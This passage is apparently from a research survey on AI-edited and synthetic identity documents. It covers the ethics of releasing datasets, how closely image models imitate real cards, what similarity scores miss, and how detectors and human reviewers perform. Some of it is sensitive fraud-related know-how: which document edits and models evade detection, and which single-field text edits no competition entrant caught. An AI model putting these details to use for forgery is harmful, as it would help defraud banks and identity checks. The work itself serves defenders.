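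Training on artificial faces seems to reduce accuracy only modestly, at least for detecting face morphs. Guan and colleagues trained their best morph detector on artificial portraits and tested it on three collections of real ones. It was five to six percentage points less accurate than the same detector trained on the collection being tested, but within two points of detectors trained on a different collection of real faces. Most of the loss therefore came from changing collections rather than from using artificial faces.

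A specimen mark across a document warns anyone who sees it that it is not a valid ID, and Guan and colleagues print "For Research Purposes" on the templates shown in their paper. But the mark also hides part of the design and gives a detector an irrelevant feature to learn. MIDV-500, on which MIDV-2020 and SIDTD both build, used official specimens with the word "specimen" digitally removed. Korshunov and colleagues point out that the supposedly genuine images in these collections therefore already contain tampering, which a good detector should flag. They left specimen marks off FantasyID so that its genuine examples would be clean, which was fairly safe because the designs are imaginary.

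Publishing only patches lets researchers study real printing without releasing a complete document. But they can't study the layout or compare one part of a card with another, so they would miss a mismatch between the printed birth date and the machine-readable zone. FakeIDet-db is also small, with cards from only 30 people in one country.

Covering the personal details on a complete document protects privacy but makes forgeries harder to detect, because the mask covers exactly the fields that forgers change. When Guan and colleagues tried it on their synthetic licences, detection fell to 50%. They also tried adding random noise to the whole image. A little noise left the detectors largely effective, but the personal data was still readable. More noise hid the data better but reduced accuracy on morphed faces from about 98% to 53%. The team calls the conflict between privacy and detection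 unsolved.

Licences will do little to stop forgers, who are already breaking the law, but they do affect defenders. A ban on commercial use would exclude the companies that run most identity checks. FantasyID allows commercial use for this reason, and Xie and colleagues chose similarly permissive terms for their data and code.

Controlled access is a much stronger safeguard. Only authorised IDnow employees may see the company's collection. This protects its customers, but Boned and colleagues acknowledge that it also prevents other researchers from using the collection in their own studies. Competitions offer a compromise. Das and colleagues describe the DeepID Challenge of 2025, which scored entries partly on a private set of 20,000 real documents. Entrants learn how well their detectors performed on real documents without receiving the documents, but they cannot study the mistakes closely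 and depend on the organiser to choose a fair sample.

Finally, a team can publish its images and withhold the instructions, code and blank templates used to make them, though the common practice is to share these too. Boned and colleagues published their generation code so that others could make more examples. They judged the risk of malicious use to be low, and their university's ethics committee approved the process. Their judgement of the risk seems right, since the code performs only basic image edits. Withholding makes more sense for blank templates of real documents, although it protects less once finished documents with the same design are public. It also prevents other teams from repeating the work, correcting it or adding new document types.

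### Does open release help defenders more than forgers?

The argument for releasing datasets openly is that other teams can then reuse them. SIDTD builds on MIDV-2020, IDNet uses two kinds of forgery from SIDTD, and Xie and colleagues used both older collections to test IDSPACE. FCMBench includes 15 driving licences from IDNet.

Detectors trained on larger collections also perform better, at least on related material. Those that Guan and colleagues trained on IDNet's Finnish and Greek documents recognised SIDTD's forgeries with 97% to 100% accuracy, while those trained on SIDTD reached only about 67% on IDNet. This is the easiest kind of transfer, however, because both collections imitate the same documents and contain the same two kinds of forgery.

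Even a large dataset of synthetic documents is of limited use to a forger, because the documents show people who do not exist and a forger usually needs a particular name and face. Forgers can already use general image editors for that. A generator that accepts any name and portrait is easier to adapt for forgery, so researchers should be more cautious about releasing one than about releasing a fixed set of images.

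The original team also cannot control how others use the documents it releases. Yang and colleagues turned the 15 IDNet licences from image files into physical cards. Their purpose was legitimate, but anyone with the files and a card printer could do the same.

The benefits of releasing invented designs and anonymised patches clearly outweigh the risks, because a forger can do very little with them. This is much less certain for realistic copies of official documents. IDNet's download count does not show whether the data went to bank engineers or forgers, and detector scores measure how useful the data is for research. Neither shows whether anyone has used a released document in a fraud.

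The benefit to defenders is also uncertain, and it may depend less on the number of synthetic documents than the size of the largest collections suggests. Das and colleagues cite work in which the quality of the genuine images mattered more than the number of attacks. They also describe a study in which real cards from just 50 people in a new country were enough to adapt a detector to that country's documents, with an average error of about 3% on printed and on-screen copies. If that result also holds for digital edits, a small collection of real documents under strict access rules could replace some of the hundreds of thousands of imitations that researchers now publish.

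A fairly simple experiment would help settle the matter. A company with a private collection could train the same detector with and without the public synthetic data, then test both versions on forgeries it had caught in real applications.

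## How close AI-edited documents come to real ones

In April 2025 Borys Musielak, a Polish engineer and investor, made a fake passport with ChatGPT and declared on LinkedIn that any check relying on images as proof was "now officially obsolete". According to Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards*, he also claimed that the passport could pass most automated KYC systems. The ability to tell AI-made documents from real ones depends on who is looking and how much detail they can see, but posts like this spread the idea that nobody can do it.

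### The right layout, the wrong printing

Vinogradov inspected the images closely, as an examiner would, drawing on knowledge of how factories print documents. The models ranged from Stable Diffusion 2, released in 2022, to Flux 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, both released in November 2025. The tasks were generating a document from scratch, placing a flat document image in an everyday scene, replacing a portrait, and adding text.

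Documents generated from scratch were the least convincing. Much of the lettering was unreadable, and the cards looked too clean to have been carried around. Several models also drew popular symbols of a place, such as bears on Californian driving licences, instead of the document's actual design. Anyone who had seen a real licence might notice such errors, even in a mediocre image.

The models did much better when they had a source image. They kept the layout and colours, and the remaining errors were mostly in the fine detail. In the portrait tests, for example, Vinogradov asked the models to imitate laser engraving and inkjet printing. The "engraved" portraits looked more like grey digital photographs, and the "inkjet" ones had a regular, artificial grain instead of the irregular ink dots of a real print. Added text was often too smooth, and its quality varied a lot between models.

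Vinogradov, the only expert to inspect these chosen examples, gives no pass rates and did not submit the images to a verification service. There was also no blind test in which the expert had to pick out the generated images from a mixed set, so it is unclear how often someone who understands printing would notice the differences in routine work. Vinogradov could not publish the tests on real documents for privacy reasons, so readers can only inspect the results for generic plastic cards.

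The argument about texture is also stronger for some images than for others. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made document images, separates local edits from images generated from scratch. An edit can keep the original layout, paper texture and camera flaws while changing only the sensitive content, so most of the printing in the picture is real and was photographed by a real camera. In Vinogradov's tests, the models often lost this advantage by changing areas they should have left alone. How closely an edited document resembles the original therefore depends heavily on how well the model confines its changes.

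Xie and colleagues had the same problem with two OpenAI models from spring 2025, GPT-4o and GPT-Image-1, which moved fields or redrew the background. Both also returned images with different dimensions from the original. The researchers judged the results themselves and show only one from each model, so the trial gives no error rate, but the differences were visible at ordinary size.

In tests on Albanian identity cards, inpainting with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, preserved the layout far better than generation from a written description, because it started from the original card. But it often misspelled the replacement text, and adjusting its settings did not reliably help. A clerk who has never met the applicant may not notice a misspelled surname, but comparing it with the machine-readable zone could reveal the error.

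### Errors that depend on the script

Das and colleagues report 200 text edits, in which English fields came out far better than Chinese or Bengali ones. These results are the closest to a measured error rate in this area. In one example, the model wrote a plausible English name beside a Chinese name with the wrong characters. Long or complex personal names caused the most trouble, because their characters have several parts or join according to special rules. Das and colleagues also show malformed Tamil letters, but give no error rate for them.

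These errors differ from missing print texture. A person who reads Bengali can spot a malformed letter at normal reading size, even in a fairly poor photograph. A reviewer who doesn't know the script, such as an employee of a foreign bank, may accept the card however sharp the image is.

The 98% success rate for English fields means only that the model formed the letters properly. Those letters can still have the wrong weight, size or spacing for the document. Das and colleagues also do not name the model that made the 200 edits. Their survey dates from July 2026, but the model may be considerably older, so the figures for Chinese and Bengali may not reflect what current models do.

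### Models available in late 2026

OpenAI now advertises improvements in the areas where earlier models failed. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a feature that lets users place comments on an image for more focused editing. 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI's claims that the new version produces richer textures, preserves the subjects of reference photos better, and follows editing instructions more reliably over several rounds. It also notes that the previous version, Images 2, had improved the handling of non-Latin languages. According to Android Authority, users can now edit the text in an image without changing the rest.

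If that last claim holds for identity documents, it removes one of the main weaknesses that Vinogradov and Xie and colleagues observed. But OpenAI had already promised "precise edits while keeping details intact" when it introduced GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025 (*New ChatGPT Images is here*), and evidently still found room for improvement.

According to Wu and colleagues, Google says Nano Banana 2 keeps subjects and objects consistent, and Alibaba says Qwen-Image 3.0 can produce multilingual text and document-style pages. They add that text accuracy still varies with the script, font size and layout. This matters for identity documents, which often combine two scripts and very small type on one card.

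Some independent evidence supports the claims about lettering. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which covers GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, reports that text rendering has clearly improved since early generative models. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), a paper on detecting fake images, reports that GPT Image 2 also produces cleaner local textures and fewer of the small faults that made earlier generators' images recognizable as fake.

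A sharp photograph of a real card contains ink dots, the grain of the plastic and sensor noise, all of which are irregular. A model could remove its own faults without reproducing any of these, so cleaner texture does not necessarily bring an image closer to a genuine document. Higher resolution does not guarantee a realistic result either. Nano Banana Pro can produce images about 4,000 pixels wide, which for a bank-sized card is roughly 1,200 dots per inch, as fine as a very good scan. Vinogradov's tests included this model, and the results still looked digital on close inspection.

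*We tested four AI models on fake IDs* (Abrar) describes a 2026 test in which Dismislab, a media research group in Bangladesh, asked four AI assistants to alter sample identity cards from Bangladesh, Malaysia and Arizona. Some of the results closely resembled the original card. In one case, the assistant also changed the faint second portrait to match the new face, so matching portraits are weak evidence that a card is genuine. Other results had obvious errors, such as a distorted photograph or the same date for the holder's birth and the card's expiry. The researchers judged the images by eye and did not try them on any official verification system.

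The other test comes from AI or Not, a company that sells AI-detection software and so has an interest in making the threat look large. Its *Synthetic Identity Documents at Scale* (2026) tested 16 commercial image generators on documents from 17 countries. By the company's own grading, five of the generators produced high-fidelity documents. AI or Not calls these fakes "KYC-grade", but a KYC check usually involves more than looking at a picture, and the company did not test the fakes against machine-readable-zone checks, chip readers, issuers' databases or face liveness tests.

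The results from Abrar and AI or Not suggest that at least some current models can produce documents that look right to a person who views them on a screen and knows roughly what they should look like. This is a real improvement on the altered backgrounds and shifted fields of 2025. Neither source set out to compare the printing with that of genuine cards. Whether the newest models also reproduce the texture of security printing is still unknown, and Vinogradov's results give some reason to doubt that they do.

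### What similarity scores measure

The three numerical scores that researchers commonly use measure visual fidelity and can miss the differences that matter to an examiner.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two aligned images patch by patch. For a patch x in one image and the matching patch y in the other, the formula is:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

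Here μ is a patch's average brightness and σ² is its variance, a measure of contrast. The covariance σₓᵧ shows whether the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical patches score 1, and the score for a whole image is the average over its patches.

Suppose a patch of a genuine card has a faint printed pattern whose brightness varies with a standard deviation of 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A forged copy has the same average brightness but is perfectly smooth. Because the averages match, the first bracket in the numerator cancels the first in the denominator. The variance of the genuine patch is 4, while the forged patch's variance and the covariance are both 0. With the standard value of C₂, about 58.5, the score is 58.5 / (4 + 58.5), or 0.94. The forgery has lost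 the entire pattern but still scores well above 0.85, the similarity that Guan and colleagues aimed for when they built IDNet.

Averaging over the whole image also hides small edits. In a test on 100 forged document pages in *VeriOrigin* (2026), a paper on protective watermarks, the altered fields covered between 0.02% and 5.3% of a page, with a median of 0.8%. If an edit covers 0.8% of the page and the score there falls from 1 to 0, the page average is still 0.992.

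Harmless changes can lower a page's similarity to the original far more than forging a name does. Embedding the *VeriOrigin* watermark in the genuine pages reduced their SSIM to 0.813, although the watermark doesn't change the documents' content. A rival watermark scored better on SSIM, at 0.910, but worse on a second measure, LPIPS, so which of the two watermarked pages is closer to the original depends on the measure.

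LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, is meant to be closer to human judgement. It passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses at several stages. Researchers weighted these responses using people's opinions about which of two distorted images looks more like an original. A lower score means a closer match. LPIPS is less sensitive than SSIM to changes that people would ignore, so it may also miss the difference between offset printing and a smooth imitation, which most people would not notice.

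DocXPand-25k, a 2024 dataset, blends invented card designs into photographs of real documents. On an LPIPS-based measure of visual similarity, its images were closer to customers' photographs than those in an older collection. But images can be realistic in this sense and still be far from forensically authentic. Vinogradov objects to IDNet because no authority ever printed its documents, and the same objection applies to these cards.

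The third measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares two collections and cannot assess a single document. A neural network turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. The program then calculates the averages (m) and covariances (S) of these numbers for the real collection, r, and the generated one, g:

FID = ‖mᵣ − m_g‖² + Tr(Sᵣ + S_g − 2(SᵣS_g)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the averages. The second measures how differently the two collections vary, with Tr meaning the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of 0 means the two sets of statistics match, and larger values are worse. A collection could score well even if every card in it had an impossible date of birth, because the network was trained to recognise objects in photographs and does not check dates.

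The network also receives each image at only 299 by 299 pixels. A passport's data page is 125 millimetres wide, so each pixel covers about 0.4 millimetres. Microprinted letters are usually smaller than that, so they disappear before the comparison begins.

Xie and colleagues found that similarity and usefulness for testing can diverge. When they gave their generator 10 or 20 sample documents instead of one, SSIM did not consistently rise, and it fell slightly in some parts of the card. Yet in another of their experiments, a detector's results on the original and synthetic documents agreed more often when the generator had more samples. The divergence was greater for simulated scans, where the card fills only about a fifth of the picture. For Albanian cards, tuning the scans for SSIM alone produced an average agreement of 51% between detector results, while including those results in the tuning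 raised it to between 96% and 99%. Das and colleagues note that no standard measure yet covers both how an image looks and how useful it is for forensic work.

### How poor images hide the differences

The differences Vinogradov found are so small that a camera can easily miss them. Suppose a printer prints 150 dots per inch on a card 85.6 millimetres wide, the standard width of a bank card. To record a repeating pattern properly, a digital image needs more than two pixels for each repeat. The table gives the number of pixels available if the camera is perfectly focused.

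| Width of the card in the image | Pixels for each repeat of the dots |
|---|---|
| 600 pixels | 1.2 |
| 1,000 pixels | 2.0 |
| 2,000 pixels | 4.0 |
| 3,000 pixels | 5.9 |

In a 600-pixel image of an identity card, a person can still read the name and recognise the face, but the printed dots are not visible even if the card is genuine.

Blur has a similar effect at higher resolutions. If the 3,000-pixel image is slightly out of focus, with a blur whose standard deviation is two pixels, the contrast of the dots drops to about a tenth of its original value. A pattern ten times as coarse loses only about 2% of its contrast. The layout therefore looks almost unchanged, but most of the evidence about the printing is lost.

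Compression then removes more detail. The common JPEG format divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. To save space, it rounds the fine patterns most heavily, because people are least likely to notice the loss. A messaging app or an upload form may compress the picture again.

A shifted field, a redrawn background or an impossible date remains visible even in a poor image, as long as a person can read the card. Poor images mostly hide faults that only an examiner would have found. Newer models produce fewer of the faults that anyone can see.

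### When the surrounding page is genuine

Even a reviewer with relevant experience may miss an edit in a document with good image quality. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested this with bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar files. AI coding agents changed the names, addresses and account or taxpayer numbers in 47 genuine PDFs, producing 134 forged files about three invented loan applicants. The agents rewrote text inside each file with a PDF editor instead of using an image model, so the fonts, layout and page geometry stayed as the banks and employers had made them.

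Three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's files. They knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the documents. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "clear" and only 14 (10.6%) included a concern that pointed to an actual edit.

All 14 involved mismatched numbers. Editing had left some account and taxpayer numbers inconsistent, and Ren and colleagues knowingly kept these errors in the files. The reviewers did best when both numbers were in the same document.

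| Inconsistency available to the reviewer | Judgements | Judgements that noted a real sign of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Within one file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Three reviewers are far too few to establish a rate for the profession. Each earned $25 or $30 for reviewing more than 40 files, which may not have encouraged much care. The study included no unaltered files, so it did not measure how often the reviewers would have suspected an honest applicant. The lead author works for Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection. Financial statements also lack the security printing of a passport, so a document examiner would have had fewer features to check than on an identity document.

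The study is still useful evidence about appearance, because Ren and colleagues could check every suspicion against the original file. In seven judgements, the reviewers thought the transactions on a savings statement looked cropped or edited, or the background was inconsistent, but the bank's genuine statements had the same shaded bands and layout.

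## Whether software and people can detect the forgeries

Software can examine traces that no loan officer would see, such as the faint noise a camera leaves across a photograph, and can instantly compare every number on a page. In published tests it catches many forgeries but also rejects many genuine documents, and a detector that does very well on one collection can do poorly on another.

### What detectors look for

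Every camera leaves a faint noise pattern in its pictures, caused by small hardware flaws and the device's image processing. An edited region often lacks that pattern. TruFor, an open detector that many researchers use as a baseline, extracts the pattern with one neural network and compares it with the visible picture using another. It produces a map of suspicious areas and a score for the whole image. Compression leaves similar clues, because a region from another file has its own compression history. Detectors for presentation attacks instead look for signs that the document shown is a copy, such as moiré from a screen or dots from a printer.

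A changed birth date takes up a tiny part of a card, so a detector that judges the whole picture at once can easily miss it. Some detectors therefore mark individual pixels as suspicious, and others examine each field separately. Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, crop out the portrait, the name and the dates of birth, issue and expiry. A small classifier estimates how likely each field is to be genuine, and the document receives the lowest estimate:

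P(document) = min(P(portrait), P(name), P(birth date), P(issue date), P(expiry date))

If four fields score 0.95 and an altered birth date scores 0.10, the average is still a high 0.78, but the minimum is 0.10. Using the minimum, however, means that a mistake about any one field can get a genuine card rejected. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of genuine fields, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one field on 23% of genuine cards.

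Detectors can also examine lettering and layout. Older programs measure the height, angle and thickness of letters or the spacing between lines, and compare the results with fixed rules. They are fast and easy to explain, but they work poorly on skilled imitations and on designs their rules don't cover. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* describes a detector that is trained on examples instead. AI models tend to leave traces in the character strokes, edges and alignment of receipts, tables and document pages, and a detector trained only on natural photographs may miss them. The proposed detector therefore maps edges, fine detail and straight lines, and combines these maps with evidence from texture.

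Consistency checks test whether the information on a document is consistent, rather than how the picture looks. A program can confirm that the holder was born before the issue date, or compare the printed name with the one in the machine-readable zone. These checks work even on a mediocre photograph, as long as the text is readable, but they can only catch a forgery that contains a contradiction.

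A service can also compare applicants with one another. Das and colleagues describe a system that groups documents by similarity, so that forgeries made in the same way tend to fall in the same group. In a collection of 20,448 Canadian identity documents, it helped find 276 cases of fraud, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. This evidence is unusually good because the forgeries came from real use rather than a laboratory, but it doesn't show how many others both methods missed.

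Someone can also ask a general multimodal model whether a document looks genuine. It may detect both an odd typeface and an impossible date without special training. Das and colleagues report that GPT-4o was much better than openly available models at finding altered text on FantasyID's cards. But in another study they cite, multimodal models with no special training had equal error rates above 45%, close to guessing. A small model trained on genuine Chilean and Mexican cards had equal error rates of 0.93% on Chilean cards and 5.99% on Mexican ones.

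### Results on FantasyID

Korshunov and colleagues tested four detectors on FantasyID, their collection of invented plastic cards. None of the detectors had been trained on these cards. The team used one part of the collection to set each threshold so that 10% of forgeries would pass, and then measured errors on a test set of 300 genuine and 1,085 manipulated images.

| Detector | Text edits accepted | Face swaps accepted | Genuine cards rejected |
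|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 0.0–0.1% | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| TruFor | 0.0–0.1% | 34.7% | 62.0% |
| FatFormer | 1.1–16.8% | 24.0% | 92.3% |
| UniFD | 7.4–14.1% | 7.3% | 92.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the rate of wrongly rejected cards as close to 50% for all detectors, but for two of them it was above 92%. UniFD's low rate of missed face swaps doesn't show that it can recognize them, because a program that rejects nearly every card will let few forgeries through.

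MMFusion, an extension of TruFor, did better on text edits than its rejection rate suggests. Researchers often measure how well a detector separates forgeries from genuine documents by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine document. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. MMFusion's AUC for text edits was above 99%, so it could tell almost all of them from genuine cards, but its threshold was far too strict for this test set. For face swaps its AUC was only 61.5%, and no threshold would have helped much.

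UniFD and FatFormer are designed to detect images that a model has generated in full, and they shrink each picture first. On a typical FantasyID photograph from an iPhone, shrinking the shorter side to UniFD's 224 pixels would reduce a letter 40 pixels high to about five. Korshunov and colleagues think this explains why both detectors did badly on small text.

Kumar and colleagues trained their field-by-field detector on FantasyID. When set to let 10% of forgeries through, it rejected 27% of genuine cards in the test on text edits, 43% in the test on face swaps and 47% when a card could have both. A detector that examined the whole document rejected 89% to 93% of genuine cards, but it is a weak baseline because it had learned almost nothing from such a small collection and was close to guessing. When people drew the boxes around the fields by hand instead of leaving the system to find them,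 the field-by-field detector's AUC for text rose from 0.926 to 0.998, so much of the remaining error came from imprecise cropping.

*TwoHead-SwinFPN* (Naseeb, Cheema and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a detector that judges whether a card is forged and marks the altered area. It missed 26 of 306 forgeries and wrongly flagged 46 of 153 genuine images, or 30%. Because two-thirds of the images were forged, a program that called every card a forgery would have scored 66.7%. The marked areas overlapped the real edits by 57% on average, but the overlap varied so much from card to card that a reviewer couldn't rely on the markings.

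### The DeepID challenge

FantasyID's cards are invented, so good results on them may not carry over to real ones. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested this. Participants received FantasyID images for training and tuning, and 26 teams submitted detectors. The organisers ran the detectors on new FantasyID images and on about 20,000 private images of real identity documents, some of which they had manipulated. The private images counted for 70% of the final score.

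The organisers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. Only six teams beat the baseline, TruFor. The table shows the top four.

| Detector | F1 on FantasyID | F1 on real documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| TruFor (baseline) | 0.807 | 0.662 |

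Sunlight won overall with an almost perfect result on FantasyID, but came third of these four on real documents. UAM-Biometrics had the best score on real documents and the worst on FantasyID. It had adjusted TruFor to the new cards while penalising large departures from the original program, which may have stopped TruFor from learning FantasyID's peculiarities. Incode had the advantage of having already trained some of its models on about 100,000 images of identity documents.

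The hardest forgeries to detect were careful edits to a single field, such as the birth date or surname, on real documents. No team did better than chance on these. The teams also failed to mark the altered area. If an edit is small enough, a program can label over 99% of pixels correctly by calling the whole card genuine, so the organisers also used a measure that gives no credit for this. On this measure, every team scored close to zero for the careful text edits.

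One team, Reagvis, added six checks on dates and ages to TruFor, along with simple tests of edges and fonts. Its overall score rose only from 0.706 to 0.709, so the checks did not make up for TruFor's weaknesses here. Date checks can do little when the altered dates remain plausible, but they might still catch careless forgers.

### Nine models and 696 photographs

In their July 2026 survey, Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available models on printed cards. They made 140 fake identity cards with the help of generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, which produced 560 attack images. They added 136 images of genuine documents. None of the models had been trained on these images or the fake cards' designs.

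| Model | APCER | BPCER | Equal error rate | BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.14% | 5.88% | 13.77% | 78.24% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.14% | 0.00% | 14.71% | 93.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.29% | 17.65% | 17.65% | 73.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.71% | 2.94% | 28.48% | 100.00% |
| DINOv2 | 27.14% | 38.24% | 29.41% | 97.06% |
| AS-DPAD | 27.86% | 32.35% | 32.32% | 79.41% |
| EdgeDoc | 30.71% | 76.47% | 47.06% | 97.79% |
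| Sunlight | 25.00% | 61.76% | 50.71% | 94.12% |
| Two-Branch | 32.14% | 82.35% | 52.14% | 100.00% |

The first two columns of figures use each model's default threshold. At those thresholds, every model accepted about a quarter of the forgeries or more. The survey's abstract gives a figure above 25% even for the strongest models, but in the full results Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 24.29%. When the team tightened the thresholds until only 1% of forgeries passed, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents.

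GPT-5 had the lowest equal error rate. Suppose a bank used it to screen 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom submitted forgeries like those in the test. At GPT-5's default APCER of 37.14%, the bank would accept about 37 of the forgeries and reject 63. At its default BPCER of 5.88%, the bank would also reject about 582 of the 9,900 honest applicants. About 90% of the 645 or so people rejected would be honest.

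The bank could choose a stricter threshold, but the cost rises quickly.

| GPT-5's threshold | Forgeries accepted, of 100 | Honest applicants rejected, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 37 | 582 |
| 10% APCER | 10 | 2,621 |
| 5% APCER | 5 | 3,203 |
| 1% APCER | 1 | 7,746 |

GPT-5 had an equal error rate of 13.77% in this test, so no threshold could keep both of its error rates within NIST's 10% limits. The other eight models were further from meeting them.

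These figures are less precise than they look. GPT-5 rejected eight of the 136 genuine images, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, or roughly 300 to 1,100 honest people in the example. The four photographs of each fake card are also not independent tests. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini have identical APCER, average confidence and spread for the forgeries, which could be a copying error in one of the two rows.

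The test also put EdgeDoc and Sunlight at a disadvantage. Both came from the DeepID challenge, where the forgeries were digital edits, but here they had to judge printed cards. They rejected most of the genuine documents even at their default thresholds. This shows how badly a detector can do outside its intended task, but it does not measure how well the two detect injected images. Das and colleagues ran the general models in June 2026, and the several newer generations released since then may do better.

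### Documents compared with ordinary photographs

Many detectors of AI-made images were trained on photographs of people, animals and landscapes. *Beyond Natural Images*, published in September 2026, tests whether they work equally well on documents. The researchers made a synthetic version of each of 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs, using the same AI models and settings for both groups. Across six detectors, the average AUC was 7.15 percentage points lower for documents. Individual drops ranged from about 1 to 15 points.

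Detectors can miss AI-made documents partly because the traces of AI are unevenly spread across the image. In one test, researchers divided each image into 25 overlapping sections and ran the detectors on every section. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most suspicious section of an AI-made document scored on average 0.33 higher than the central section, compared with 0.24 for ordinary images. Many detectors examine only the centre, which on a document may be blank paper.

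Four of the five detectors in this experiment caught more AI-made samples when they examined dense text than when they examined areas without text. With each threshold set to accept 95% of genuine images, one detector's catch rate rose from 45% to 63%. An earlier benchmark had instead found that accuracy falls as text becomes denser. *Beyond Natural Images* offers a convincing explanation: dense text makes real and synthetic images easier to separate, but it also shifts the detector's scores, so a fixed threshold no longer separates them well. For one detector, the right threshold was 0.78 for areas without text and 0.21 for dense text.

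The researchers then built AIGDoc, a larger collection with about 27,000 AI-made document images. Half the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2%. The researchers' own detector scored 69.5% when trained on ordinary photographs and used to analyse the centre of each image. Analysing the area with the densest text instead raised this to 79.1%, and training on documents as well raised it to 85.3%.

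The document-trained detector's accuracy varied widely around that average. It was more than 99% accurate on edits by some AI models, but only 61% accurate on those by one recent commercial model. It also did poorly on edited electronic documents that nobody had photographed. On one such set, training on photographed documents reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 65.6%.

AIGDoc contains receipts, invoices, books and exam papers, but no identity documents. Findings about text from AIGDoc may apply only partly to identity documents, because a detector that examines the densest text could miss a swapped portrait.

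### How well people do

Most experiments on human detection use ordinary pictures rather than identity documents. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and repeated attempts helped little. However, Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, and people spent only about seven seconds on each. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds mixed results across types of media. In one large international study, people often did no better than chance with images, audio or text.

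A document checker has a different task and may know what a genuine card looks like, so these results are only indirect evidence. Experiments with identity documents have mostly studied the portrait. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare. People tend to overlook things they seldom encounter, which is a serious problem in a job where nearly every document is genuine. However, a "fake" ID in this research can be a genuine card presented by someone else, as *You shall not pass* explains. The checker then has to notice that the faces differ, and skill at inspecting the printing would not help.

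Training does not always help people detect morphed portraits. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, viewers accepted 68% of evenly blended portraits, but simple instructions reduced this to 21%. *Face morphing attacks* used better morphs, closer to what the researchers expected criminals to use. People detected these poorly and training did not help, while a simple computer model did better than they did. Instructions may have worked in the earlier experiment because the cruder morphs had visible flaws people could look for.

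The loan reviewers studied by Ren and colleagues are the closest match to someone checking an AI-edited document. The only real signs of forgery they noticed were mismatched numbers, and they missed many of those. No reviewer noticed when the account number on a payslip differed from the one on a bank statement. Software could make that comparison every time, but it would have to allow for honest people with several accounts.

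This suggests having software compare the details and people investigate the discrepancies. If reviewers examine only the cases that software flags, forgeries also make up a larger share of what they see and may be easier to notice. In the GPT-5 example, forgers are 1% of all applicants but about 10% of those the model flags. However, the reviewers would never see the 37 forgeries that the model accepted, and they would still have to clear 582 honest people.

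None of these experiments asked trained document examiners to pick out AI-edited identity documents, though Vinogradov's observations about printing suggest that examiners could do much better with sharp images.

### Why good scores carry over badly

A detector can score well by learning an accidental difference between the genuine and forged images in a collection. Sunlight's team noticed that FantasyID's genuine training images were saved at JPEG quality 95 and the forged ones at 75. Naseeb and colleagues found that genuine files averaged 1.15 megabytes and forged ones 0.41. They regard this difference as possible extra evidence of forgery, but it mainly reflects how the researchers saved the files. A detector that relied on it could reject an honest applicant whose phone compresses pictures heavily. Both teams varied the compression during training, which should make such differences less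 useful to a detector but may not eliminate the problem.

Genuine documents also vary much more in practice than in research collections. Korshunov and colleagues attribute much of the decline in the DeepID challenge to the change from FantasyID's clean images to real cards photographed by hand. More realistic training data probably helps. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2025) describes a track in which teams could add private data to public collections. The best team in that track had an equal error rate of 6.36%, compared with 11.44% for the best team in the other track. Different teams won the two tracks, so better software may explain part of the gap. Outsiders cannot inspect private training data or check results that depend on it.

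A detector that still separates forgeries from genuine documents in a new setting may need a new threshold, as happened with text edits on FantasyID and with dense text in *Beyond Natural Images*. A bank would therefore need to recalibrate a detector on its own applicants' documents, and do so again when phones or document designs change. It would also need to know reliably which past applicants submitted forgeries. Its records leave out the forgeries that passed unnoticed, so its own estimate of the APCER is likely to be too low.

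Benchmarks also use fixed sets of forgeries, so they don't reflect later changes in criminals' methods. Microblink, which sells document checks, ran a competition in 2026 to test detectors under changing conditions. In *What We Learned from the First FREUID Challenge*, D'elia reports that 266 teams took part and warns that a model can struggle with unfamiliar documents, cameras or attacks. Microblink has a commercial interest in describing fraud as constantly changing, but the DeepID results support the warning.

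### Who is wrongly rejected

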